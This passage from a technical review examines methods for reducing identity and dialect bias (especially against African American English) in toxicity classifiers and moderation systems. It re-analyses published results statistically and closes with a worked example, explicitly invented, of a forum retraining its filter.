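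Suppose 300 of 3,000 sentences are toxic, and a classifier catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 100 harmless ones, for an F1 of 26%. If a lower cut-off lets it catch 120 and wrongly flag 250, its F1 rises to 36%, although a smaller share of its flags is correct. Flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 18%. F1 therefore cannot show whether training with Learned-Mixin helped the classifier recognise subtle abuse, but precision and recall at several cut-offs would.

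The sentences are also not tweets. A low score may partly reflect unfamiliar writing, although that affects all the classifiers being compared.

### Repeating the experiment on the Davidson dataset

Zhou trained new classifiers on the Davidson dataset instead of using it to test the ones trained on the Founta dataset. The results are therefore evidence about whether the methods work with other training data, but they do not show how well a corrected classifier performs on tweets unlike those it was trained on.

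Filtering failed because 83% of the tweets in this dataset carry a toxic label. Each filter kept half of the data, with these effects on the toxic share and on the correlations with the toxic label:

| Training data | Toxic share | Identity mentions (NOI) | Slurs (OI) | Swear words (ONI) | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 83.1% | 0.0287 | 0.4320 | 0.2610 | 0.4061 |
| Random half | 83.1% | 0.0288 | 0.4312 | 0.2621 | 0.4011 |
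| AFLite | 76.7% | 0.0342 | 0.4708 | 0.2835 | 0.4236 |
| Ambiguous | 67.4% | 0.0493 | 0.4683 | 0.3230 | 0.4445 |
| Hard | 66.5% | 0.0521 | 0.4533 | 0.3190 | 0.4426 |
| Easy | 99.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0771 | 0.0396 | 0.0928 |

AFLite and the hard and ambiguous subsets raised every correlation, although they were meant to lower them. When most tweets are toxic, the easy ones are mostly toxic too, so removing them leaves a larger share of non-toxic tweets. Correlations tend to be higher when the two labels are closer to balance, and a drop from 83% to 66% toxic could by itself raise a correlation by about a quarter if the words stayed about as frequent. That is enough to explain the rise in the hard subset for slurs, swear words and AAE. It does not explain the rise for identity mentions, but their correlation is tiny throughout.

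The easy half has the lowest correlations only because it has so few non-toxic tweets, about 30 out of roughly 10,000. If 80% of the tweets in this half contained a slur, the correlation between slurs and the toxic label could not exceed 0.11, even if every tweet with a slur were toxic. A classifier trained on this half could label 99.7% of it correctly by calling every tweet toxic. Removing toxic tweets to restore the original balance would have left fewer than 200 tweets to train on.

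Zhou also trained Learned-Mixin against all three word groups on the full Davidson data. The FPR rose for two groups and fell for one.

| Group | Uncorrected | Learned-Mixin | Smallest counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity mentions (NOI) | 25.00% | 28.57% | 7 and 8 of 28 tweets |
| Slurs and reclaimed slurs (OI) | 57.14% | 42.86% | 4 and 3 of 7 tweets |
| Swear words (ONI) | 63.64% | 72.73% | 7 and 8 of 11 tweets |

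Each change is consistent with a difference of one tweet. The percentages would be the same if every group had twice as many tweets, but each change would still be only two tweets. Neither the drop of 14 points nor the rise of 9 points is evidence of a real effect. F1 on the whole test set fell from 97.81% to 97.69%, but this is also weak evidence about bias, since a rule that flagged every tweet would score about 91%.

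### Bias in current moderation systems

The classifiers in these experiments are several years old, and platforms are replacing systems like them. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective, the toxicity scorer used in many of the early audits. After that date, researchers will no longer be able to test corrections against live Perspective scores.

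Older classifiers of this type remain in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a public model trained on Jigsaw's comment data, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the standard English tweets. Ghimire treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, though some may not be, so the comparison has the same weakness as the racial gap test.

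Commercial moderation services have similar problems with identity words. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The services often relied on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech), and they missed hate expressed indirectly. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

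The direction of dialect bias varies between systems. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested three text filters that can screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite each of 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard English into five other varieties.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged, standard English | Harmless prompts flagged, AAE | Toxic prompts caught, standard English | Toxic prompts caught, AAE |
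|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T and LatentGuard flagged more AAE prompts, both harmless and toxic. OpenAI's service hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in either dialect, but it missed more toxic prompts in AAE. A correction designed to remove flags from AAE text would make it miss even more of them.

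Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting to the dialect or just to unusual text. They added typing errors to the standard prompts until a language model's internal representation had shifted as far as it did for the dialect version. The errors had almost no effect on NSFW-T's false alarms. The typing errors lowered the OpenAI service's detection rate by 1.2 points, which leaves about 2 points of the 3.1-point drop attributable to AAE.

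Sabadin and colleagues give another reason to measure both kinds of error. They tested five open systems, including two current guard models (language models fine-tuned to judge whether text is safe), in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at separating harmful messages from harmless ones that resemble them. Counting only false positives could make the language a system understood worst look like the one it treated most fairly. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a moderation company, but the tests use public data.

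Sabadin and colleagues also describe an existing test for lexical bias, HateCheck (2021), which contains hateful and harmless sentences that share a word. One harmless sentence is "That's a great f\*cking idea." The four systems in the original HateCheck study correctly labeled almost all such profanity as harmless, but only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs. A correction can therefore pass the test on swear words and still fail it on slurs.

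Reclaimed slurs are still difficult for newer systems. *Policy Over Purpose* compared the judgements of eight such systems with those of people from the communities concerned, using 300 posts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not free-standing posts.

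Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators and models were given different instructions. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, but the study's description of the models' basic prompt doesn't include this instruction. Without it, a model would have to infer who is speaking, which makes the task harder.

### Dialect bias in general-purpose language models

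General-purpose language models are now also used for moderation, and 18 of the 19 that Törnberg tested rated messages as toxic more often when they were in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models gave different sentiment labels to the AAE and standard versions of the same tweet in 15% to 53% of pairs. The study measured sentiment, but its method would also suit a toxicity test.

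The method deals with a common objection to matched pairs, which is that the translation may have changed the meaning. A language model translates a real AAE tweet into standard English and then back into AAE. The researchers keep only the tweets for which the original and the back-translation receive the same label, and for which native speakers found the back-translation natural. They then compute

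P(y<sub>AAE</sub> = y<sub>standard</sub> | y<sub>AAE</sub> = y<sub>back</sub>)

where y is the label the model gives to each version. If the two AAE versions agree and the standard one differs, dialect is the likely cause. For Gemma-3, one of the six models, agreement was 84.9% on all pairs and 86.6% on the restricted set, so poor translation explained little of the disagreement.

Test results can depend heavily on how the AAE text was produced. Mire and colleagues used automatic rules to produce AAE versions of texts. Their 17 reward models were less accurate on these versions, 12 of them significantly so, and all 17 scored the mainstream version of a text higher than the AAE version. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models scored the AAE version significantly higher and only six scored it significantly lower.

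Awkward machine-made AAE may therefore have caused part of the apparent bias, although the researchers also had to score the human-written pairs without the prompt that reward models normally use. Other studies have found that artificial AAE understates the bias against real AAE. Human-written pairs are safer for testing a correction.

Stating an identity and writing in a dialect can also have opposite effects on a model's safety behaviour. *Dialect vs Demographics* gave two open models the same tasks with either a short introduction such as "I'm Black Male" or an instruction written in AAE. The introduction increased refusals, while the AAE instruction reduced them to almost zero. The experiment tested answers to users rather than toxicity detection, but it is another reason to test dialect separately from identity words.

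### Applying the three corrections to these systems

Which corrections are possible depends on how much of the system the developer controls.

| Correction | What it requires | Closed moderation service | Guard model with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | Training texts and their labels | No | Yes |
| Filtering | Training texts and a new training run | No | Yes |
| Learned-Mixin | Label probabilities and control of training | No | Yes |
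| Specialist ensemble | The system's decisions | Yes | Yes |

If an open model's original training data is unavailable, the developer can fine-tune the model further on a corrected dataset. Learned-Mixin suits guard models that give a probability for each verdict. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, scores a text by the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the answer to whether the text breaks a policy, so a developer could use Learned-Mixin to combine that probability with a bias-only model's. Of these corrections, a customer of a closed service could add only a specialist ensemble.

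Developers of guard models already relabel their data on a large scale, usually with other language models:

- For *Protect* (2025), a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by clearing items wrongly marked as failing.
- For *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese guard model, four language models voted on each label and a fifth broke ties.
- For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three models from different companies labelled the data, and the first round accepted a label only if all three agreed.
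- For *DT-Guard* (2026), human experts checked the changes on which the automatic annotations were unanimous, and the developers removed the cases that the experts rejected.

These procedures are meant to improve label quality in general, and they could reduce or increase dialect bias. Two of the three voters in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are among the 19 models in Törnberg's experiment, so at least one of the two rated AAE messages as toxic more often. A unanimous vote would keep any bias that the voters share.

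The procedure in *DT-Guard* includes human checks, but removing posts could still hurt the guard model. Suppose the models unanimously change a harmless AAE post's correct label from "safe" to "unsafe", and the experts reject the change. If the post is then dropped, the guard model loses the kind of example it needs.

No published study appears to have measured dialect or identity bias in a current guard model before and after relabeling, filtering with AFLite or data maps, or training with Learned-Mixin. Pairing such a model with a dialect specialist also appears to be untested. The results on RoBERTa and BERT may carry over to current guard models, but this is still an assumption.

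In the closest test, Kim and colleagues varied the mix of dialects in the training data. They retrained a filter with the same design as NSFW-T on about 4,200 prompts. When all the prompts were in standard English, the filter's false positive rate differed between standard English and the other varieties by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the prompts, or about 40, were in the other varieties, the difference fell to 0.1 points.

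The result is striking, but the task was unusually easy. The harmless prompts came from ordinary photo captions and the toxic ones from a collection of risky requests, and the retrained filter separated them with nearly 100% accuracy. The same language model also wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. Every rewritten prompt kept the label of its original, so the experiment addresses a shortage of dialect data, not labeling errors by annotators who misread the dialect.

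If a system takes a written policy, developers can change its instructions without retraining it. *Policy Over Purpose* instructed ShieldGemma that reclaimed language does not break the policy, which raised the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 it would have scored by always answering "reclaimed". The estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so real insults also became more likely to pass. Definitions in the prompt also helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse.

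*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses activation steering, which changes a model's internal states while it runs. The method computes the average difference between these states for AAE and standard English texts, then adds a multiple of that difference. This made the six models more likely to continue AAE text in AAE. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative method, among those tested were prompting and fine-tuning. The researchers measured dialect choice, so it is unknown whether steering would also reduce false toxicity flags.

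## Choosing a method for each kind of bias

No correction works best against every kind of bias. The table shows roughly how many non-toxic tweets in the Founta test set each of Zhou's classifiers flagged as toxic. The number after each group is its total count of non-toxic tweets, inferred from the published percentages. A dash means Zhou reported no result.

| | Uncorrected | Random third | AFLite | Ambiguous | Hard | Easy | Learned-Mixin, swear words | Learned-Mixin, all word groups | Learned-Mixin, dialect | Relabeled |
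|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity mentions (NOI), 293 | 30 | 27 | 33 | 22 | 18 | 17 | 41 | 33 | – | – |
| Slurs (OI), 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | – | – |
| Swear words (ONI), 205 | 133 | 138 | 139 | 132 | 127 | 124 | 90 | 91 | – | – |
| African American English (AAE), 394 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 63 | 54 | 77 | – | – | 63 | 50 |
| F1, whole test set | 92.33% | 92.18% | 91.94% | 92.45% | 92.61% | 91.94% | 85.59% | 86.94% | 92.26% | 91.64% |

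### Which differences are larger than chance

One quick way to check whether two false positive rates differ by more than chance is to divide their difference by its standard error, treating the rates as if they came from separate samples. A ratio of about 2 or more would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The table allows 28 comparisons with the uncorrected classifier, so one or two could reach that ratio by chance even if no method had any effect.

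A paired test could be more sensitive, but it requires the number of disagreements, which can't be determined from the published rates. The rates can be used to calculate how few disagreements there would have to be for the test to reach p < 0.05.

| Comparison | Group | False alarms | Difference ÷ standard error | Disagreements at which a paired test reaches p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned-Mixin (swear words) and uncorrected | ONI | 90 and 133 | 4.4 | Any possible number |
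| Hard and uncorrected | NOI | 18 and 30 | 1.8 | 30 or fewer |
| Relabeled and uncorrected | AAE | 50 and 66 | 1.6 | 58 or fewer |
| Hard and uncorrected | AAE | 54 and 66 | 1.2 | 30 or fewer |
| Learned-Mixin (all word groups) and uncorrected | OI | 10 and 12 | 0.9 | None (p = 0.5 at best) |
| Relabeled and hard | AAE | 50 and 54 | 0.4 | None (p = 0.125 at best) |

Only Learned-Mixin's reduction for swear words is clearly beyond chance in the unpaired check. Relabeling's reduction in false alarms for AAE may well be real too. It would fail the paired test only if the relabeled classifier had removed at least 38 of the 66 original false alarms and added 22 new ones, which is a lot of change from relabeling about 1% of the data.

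These calculations assume that the test tweets are all different. Ramponi and Tonelli removed 10,911 duplicates from the Founta dataset, where some tweets had more than 100 copies, and kept 74,491 tweets. The removed and kept tweets add up to nearly all of the 86,000 that Zhou used, so Zhou's data probably includes the copies. If a harmless tweet appears five times in the test set, a classifier that misjudges it makes five errors instead of one, and the ratios understate the uncertainty.

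### Does relabeling beat the other corrections?

Zhou concludes that debiasing a model trained on biased data "is not as effective as simply relabeling the data". Zhou tested the classifier trained on relabeled data only for dialect bias, so the claim can only apply to that bias.

Even for dialect, relabeling and filtering were not tested under equal conditions. The classifier for relabeling trained on the full data, and the ones for filtering trained on a third of it. This probably mattered little, since the classifier trained on a random third flagged as many harmless AAE tweets as the one trained on everything. Zhou kept the share of toxic tweets in the training data constant when filtering, but relabeling lowered it by about one percentage point, which could by itself reduce flags.

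Relabeling used a dialect model and GPT-3, while the filters used neither. The fairest comparison for relabeling is therefore the dialect version of Learned-Mixin, which also used the dialect model and the full data. Learned-Mixin flagged 63 harmless AAE tweets, and relabeling flagged 50.

Relabeling's four-tweet lead over the hard subset is larger than the variation between training runs (the standard deviations were 0.0 and 0.2 points), so it probably isn't due to chance in training. But it is little evidence of how the two classifiers would compare on other tweets. Relabeling's smaller racial gap is a better argument for it. Relabeling did at least as well against dialectal bias as anything else in Zhou's comparison, a weaker conclusion than Zhou's.

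### Invariant rationalization

In the method of Chuang and colleagues, the network that selects words from each tweet learns to minimise

L<sub>alone</sub> + L<sub>reg</sub> + λ · max(0, L<sub>alone</sub> − L<sub>group</sub>)

Here L<sub>alone</sub> is the error of the classifier that sees only the selected words, L<sub>group</sub> is the error of the one that also knows the tweet's group, and L<sub>reg</sub> keeps the selection short and made up of neighbouring words. The last term adds a penalty when knowing the group improves the prediction. In the harmless tweet "Sh\*ts crazy but bet they'll blame us", the network left out the swear word and kept "blame".

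The groups were either Zhou's word groups or the dialect model's categories. The counts below come from Chuang and colleagues' percentages, and all four classifiers use RoBERTa-base.

| | NOI (of 293) | ONI (of 205) | AAE (of 394) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 25 | 130 | 67 | 91.7% |
| Invariant rationalization, word groups | 10 | 125 | 77 | 91.0% |
| Invariant rationalization, dialect groups | 10 | 119 | 55 | 91.0% |
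| Listed words deleted | 54 | 126 | 74 | 90.9% |

False alarms on tweets with identity mentions fell from 8.4% to 3.4%, a drop that passes the unpaired check with a ratio of 2.6. But the version that used dialect groups reduced these false alarms just as much without any information about identity words. The reduction may therefore come mostly from flagging fewer tweets overall, which would fit the additional toxic tweets with identity mentions, about 35, that it missed.

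The way Chuang and colleagues chose their final models could contribute to this. They considered the versions saved during training whose F1 on the development set was within three points of the best, and picked the one with the lowest false positive rate. They describe this rule only for models trained with their method. An uncorrected classifier chosen the same way might also flag fewer harmless tweets.

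The version that used word groups flagged about ten more harmless AAE tweets than the uncorrected classifier. The increase could be due to chance, but it is a good reason to measure dialectal bias after correcting for bias tied to words.

### Deleting and masking words

False alarms on identity mentions rose after the listed words were deleted, and the rise is well beyond chance (a ratio of 3.6). When Ramponi and Tonelli deleted words, false alarms fell. One likely reason is that they deleted only identity terms such as "muslim" and "women", while Chuang and colleagues also deleted swear words and slurs. Without swear words, a classifier loses its best evidence and has to rely more on the surrounding text, which may carry the same bias.

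Ramponi and Tonelli got better results by masking, which replaces every identity term in the training data with the same special token. The classifier can associate this token with hate speech, but that does no harm because the token never appears in the posts it later classifies. If the terms are deleted instead, the classifier may associate neighbouring words with hate speech.

The table gives averages over BERT classifiers trained on posts from Twitter, Reddit, Gab or Stormfront. The false positive rate (FPR) covers posts with identity terms, and F1 is the average for the hateful and non-hateful classes.

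| | FPR, same platform | FPR, other platforms | F1, same platform | F1, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 17.4% | 23.6% | 73.6% | 64.0% |
| Most ambiguous third | 18.5% | 26.0% | 71.5% | 62.9% |
| Identity terms deleted | 13.3% | 17.2% | 72.0% | 62.6% |
| Identity terms masked | 9.1% | 11.8% | 72.3% | 62.0% |

For bias tied to identity mentions, masking has stronger support than any method in Zhou's comparison, because it reduced false alarms in all 16 combinations of training and test platform. It roughly halved false alarms and lowered F1 by one to two points.

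In Ramponi and Tonelli's experiments, filtering did not help on average, and on Twitter it raised the FPR from 11.0% to 14.7%, whereas Zhou's ambiguous subset had lowered it. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Ramponi and Tonelli counted only hateful tweets as positive, about 5% of the data, and do not describe keeping that share constant as they filtered. If hateful tweets are more often ambiguous than others, filtering increased their share of the data, and the classifier would flag more tweets.

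### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to remove dialect from the classifier's internal representation of a text. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, an encoder turns the tweet into numbers, a classifier predicts toxicity from them, and an adversary predicts whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, two steps alternate. The adversary learns to detect the dialect, and then the encoder and classifier learn to minimise

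α · L<sub>toxicity</sub> + (1 − α) · L<sub>adversary</sub>

L<sub>adversary</sub> is lowest when the adversary can do no better than an even guess. The researchers set α to 0.05. They chose both the baseline and the corrected model for a low false positive rate, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be under Chuang and colleagues' rule.

On the Founta dataset, the share of AAE tweets wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On another 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, which the researchers assumed were harmless, the share called abusive fell from 16.4% to 14.3%, or by about 430 tweets. With so many tweets, the difference can't be due to sampling chance. However, the researchers report no matching rates for white-aligned tweets, so the classifier may have flagged fewer tweets from all groups.

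On the Davidson dataset, the false positive rate for AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Only 49 AAE tweets in the test set were non-toxic, so the rise amounts to about two tweets.

*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025), written in 2020, tested the same method and a similar one on the Founta dataset. The adversary's accuracy fell from 83% to below 35% in most cases, but the gap in false positives between dialects hardly changed, possibly because the classifier relied on particular words more than on the dialect itself. The adversary's low accuracy doesn't prove that the dialect information was gone, though, since a newly trained adversary might recover it.

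When Iftimie and Zinn gave both dialects the same mix of labels in the training data, the share of African American English tweets wrongly called abusive fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, but the share wrongly called hateful rose from 1.5% to 4.4% with one method and 3.4% with the other. The dialects were treated more alike partly because false alarms on white-aligned tweets also rose. When they merged the abusive and hateful classes, as a toxicity filter would, the improvement disappeared.

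### Reweighting word pairs

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media*, gave each training tweet i a weight of 1 + α<sub>i</sub>, chosen so that no two-word phrase would be strongly tied to one label. For phrase j and label c, they computed

b<sub>jc</sub> = (total weight of tweets with phrase j and label c) / (total weight of tweets with phrase j)

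The method then looks for weights that minimise Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>c</sub> b<sub>jc</sub> + λ‖α‖², where b<sub>jc</sub> is the weighted share of tweets containing phrase j that have label c, and the last term discourages large weights. For example, if 90 of 100 tweets with "his ass" are toxic, b is 0.9 for the toxic label. Giving each of the ten non-toxic tweets nine times its normal weight lowers b to 0.5.

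They tested BERT classifiers on 10,000 AAE and 10,000 white-aligned tweets without toxicity labels. The table gives the average probability that a tweet belongs to each class.

| Training data | Class | AAE, before and after | White-aligned, before and after | Ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 36.0%, 19.3% | 14.3%, 10.6% | 2.5, 1.8 |
| Davidson | Hate | 5.8%, 4.3% | 2.6%, 3.1% | 2.2, 1.4 |
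| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 4.9%, 2.8% | 0.5%, 0.7% | 10.6, 3.7 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 16.2%, 23.5% | 5.5%, 9.2% | 2.9, 2.6 |

All four ratios fell, but the probability of a sexism label rose in both groups, and the gap between the groups widened from 10.7 to 14.3 points. That classifier would have left AAE speakers worse off despite the better ratio. F1 fell from 91% to 86% on the Davidson dataset and from 81% to 78% on the other.

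Reweighting has still produced one of the few promising results on the Davidson dataset, where filtering failed. It can give the few non-toxic AAE tweets more influence without discarding any others. Zhou left reweighting for future work, so there is no direct comparison with relabeling.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues compared several corrections on two sets of online comments. Counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training comments with the identity words swapped, did best. For every type of bias, dataset and model they tested, it reduced individual unfairness, which measures how much predictions change when the identity in a comment is swapped. This is expected because the method trains on swapped comments, and it doesn't show that harmless comments are flagged less often. Swapping the group can also change a comment's meaning and make its label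 wrong.

Balancing the groups and labels in the training data came second, with improvements in 58% of cases on Civil Comments and 75% on the Jigsaw data. Another method, causal debiasing, reduced religious bias in every model on the Jigsaw data but gender bias in none. On Civil Comments, it reduced gender bias in every model but religious bias in only one. Using results from one dataset to predict how the method would perform on the other could therefore be misleading.

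Setting a separate cut-off for each identity avoids retraining, but it did not even out the error rates when Surana searched for the best cut-offs. The excess error rate fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments that mention white people, and it rose from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments that mention Muslims. Some harmless comments scored as high as toxic ones, so no cut-off could separate them.

### Steps for choosing

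1. Find out whether the labels or the sample is at fault. Ask people who know the dialect or belong to the group to relabel a few hundred of the group's training posts without seeing the old labels. If they overturn many toxic labels, the labels are at fault. If they agree with the labels but nearly all the group's posts are toxic, the sample is. Garg and colleagues treat lexical bias as a consequence of these two faults, so finding a bias against a word doesn't settle the question.
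2. Count the non-toxic test posts in each group. If the false positive rate falls from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting it with about n = 7.8 · [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)² posts. Learned-Mixin's effect on swear words needs only about 85 harmless tweets. The hard subset's effect on identity mentions needs about 750, and relabeling's effect on AAE about 1,140. A paired test usually needs fewer.
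3. Pick a method that suits both the fault and the group, using the table below.
4. Fix the acceptable loss before looking at the test results, as a number of missed toxic posts for each harmless post spared. A limit on F1 is harder to interpret. Chuang and colleagues' allowance of three points would permit roughly 300 more errors on the Founta test set.
5. Retest every group, including those the correction was not meant for, over several training runs. Garg and colleagues use the term "bias shift" for a correction that moves bias elsewhere. Include newly labelled posts from the platform itself, because performance can collapse on unfamiliar text. Surana's ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on news comments but only 0.564 on social media posts, where 0.5 is guessing.

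| Bias | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identity mentions (NOI) | Mask identity terms in training, or add harmless posts that mention the group | Missing more abuse aimed at the group |
| Slurs and reclaimed slurs (OI) | Collect more harmless examples, labelled by members of the group | The text may not show who is speaking |
| Swear words (ONI) | Learned-Mixin, with several penalty weights | Missing many toxic posts, and new false alarms on posts without swear words |
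| Dialect (AAE) | Have speakers relabel toxic-labelled posts, and add ordinary AAE posts | Too few speakers, or a dialect model that selects the wrong posts |

Experiments directly support the recommendations for masking and Learned-Mixin, but the advice on slurs is weaker because it is based mainly on the lack of any result worth following.

The acceptable loss depends heavily on how common toxic posts are. If t is the toxic share of a group's posts, then

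missed toxic posts per harmless post spared = t / (1 − t) · (rise in miss rate) / (fall in false positive rate)

For swear words, Learned-Mixin raised the miss rate by 18 percentage points and lowered the false positive rate by 21. In Zhou's test set, where 94% of tweets with swear words are labelled toxic, that means about 13 more toxic tweets missed for each harmless one no longer flagged. On a platform where 20% of posts with swear words are toxic, the same changes in error rates would mean about 0.2 more toxic posts missed for each harmless one no longer flagged. Learned-Mixin could therefore be acceptable in use despite its poor result on the test set, although the error rates may also differ on the platform's own posts.

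### A forum that removes harmless AAE posts

Suppose users of a music forum complain that its filter removes ordinary posts in AAE. The forum trained the filter on 40,000 of its own posts. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The dialect model identifies 1,500 of the training posts as AAE, of which 1,200 are labeled toxic. Three speakers of AAE read 200 of the 1,200, mixed with posts labeled non-toxic so that they can't guess the original labels, and judge 60 of the 200 to be non-toxic. About 360 of the 1,200 labels are therefore probably wrong. Correcting them would still leave 56% of the AAE posts labeled toxic, compared with 25% of the other posts, so the sample is biased as well.

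The existing test set has only 40 non-toxic AAE posts. The developer hopes to reduce the false positive rate from 20% to 12%, and detecting that change requires about 325. The developer draws AAE posts at random from everything users submitted, including what the filter removed, until the speakers have confirmed 350 harmless ones. The developer also needs toxic posts to measure how much abuse the filter misses. The old filter would score perfectly on posts it had removed itself, so the developer uses 200 toxic posts that moderators removed by hand before the forum had a filter.

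Before retraining, the forum decides to accept at most one additional missed abusive post for every 20 harmless posts no longer wrongly flagged. The speakers then review all 1,200 toxic labels. At three judgements per post and 30 seconds per judgement, this takes about 30 hours of combined work. They also label 1,000 ordinary AAE posts to add to the training data.

The old filter flagged 70 of the 350 harmless posts, and the new one flags 44. The new filter cleared 34 of the old false alarms and added 8, a split that would rarely happen by chance (p < 0.001). It misses 28 of the 200 toxic posts, up from 20. If users write 10,000 AAE posts a week and 2% are toxic, the new filter would wrongly flag about 730 fewer harmless posts each week and miss about 8 more toxic ones. Given the size of the test, the increase in missed posts could be as high as 21, which is still within the forum's limit.

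The developer also checks posts that contain swear words, mention minorities or use other dialects. If the forum rented its filter and could not retrain it, a specialist ensemble would be the realistic option.

### Combinations that nobody has tested

If most of the forum's remaining false alarms contained swear words, the developer might train Learned-Mixin on the relabeled posts. Relabeling and Learned-Mixin address different faults, and better labels would give Learned-Mixin more examples of harmless swearing to learn from. Masking identity terms in relabeled data is plausible for the same reason. No published study appears to have tried either combination on toxic language.

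Relabeling could also make filtering work better. A corrected label on an AAE tweet goes against the pattern in the remaining wrong labels, so a data map would probably place the tweet in the hard region. A developer who trains on hard tweets would then keep it. Chuang and colleagues expect relabeling or filtering to improve their method, but did not test this. They also used word groups and dialect groups only separately. Groups defined by both might prevent the rise in AAE false alarms that came with the word groups.

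Corrections can also interfere with each other. Setting aside uncertain comments lowered the error rate of Surana's ordinary classifier. After training with group DRO, however, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as more were set aside. A platform that sends uncertain posts to moderators should therefore test the correction and the review process together.
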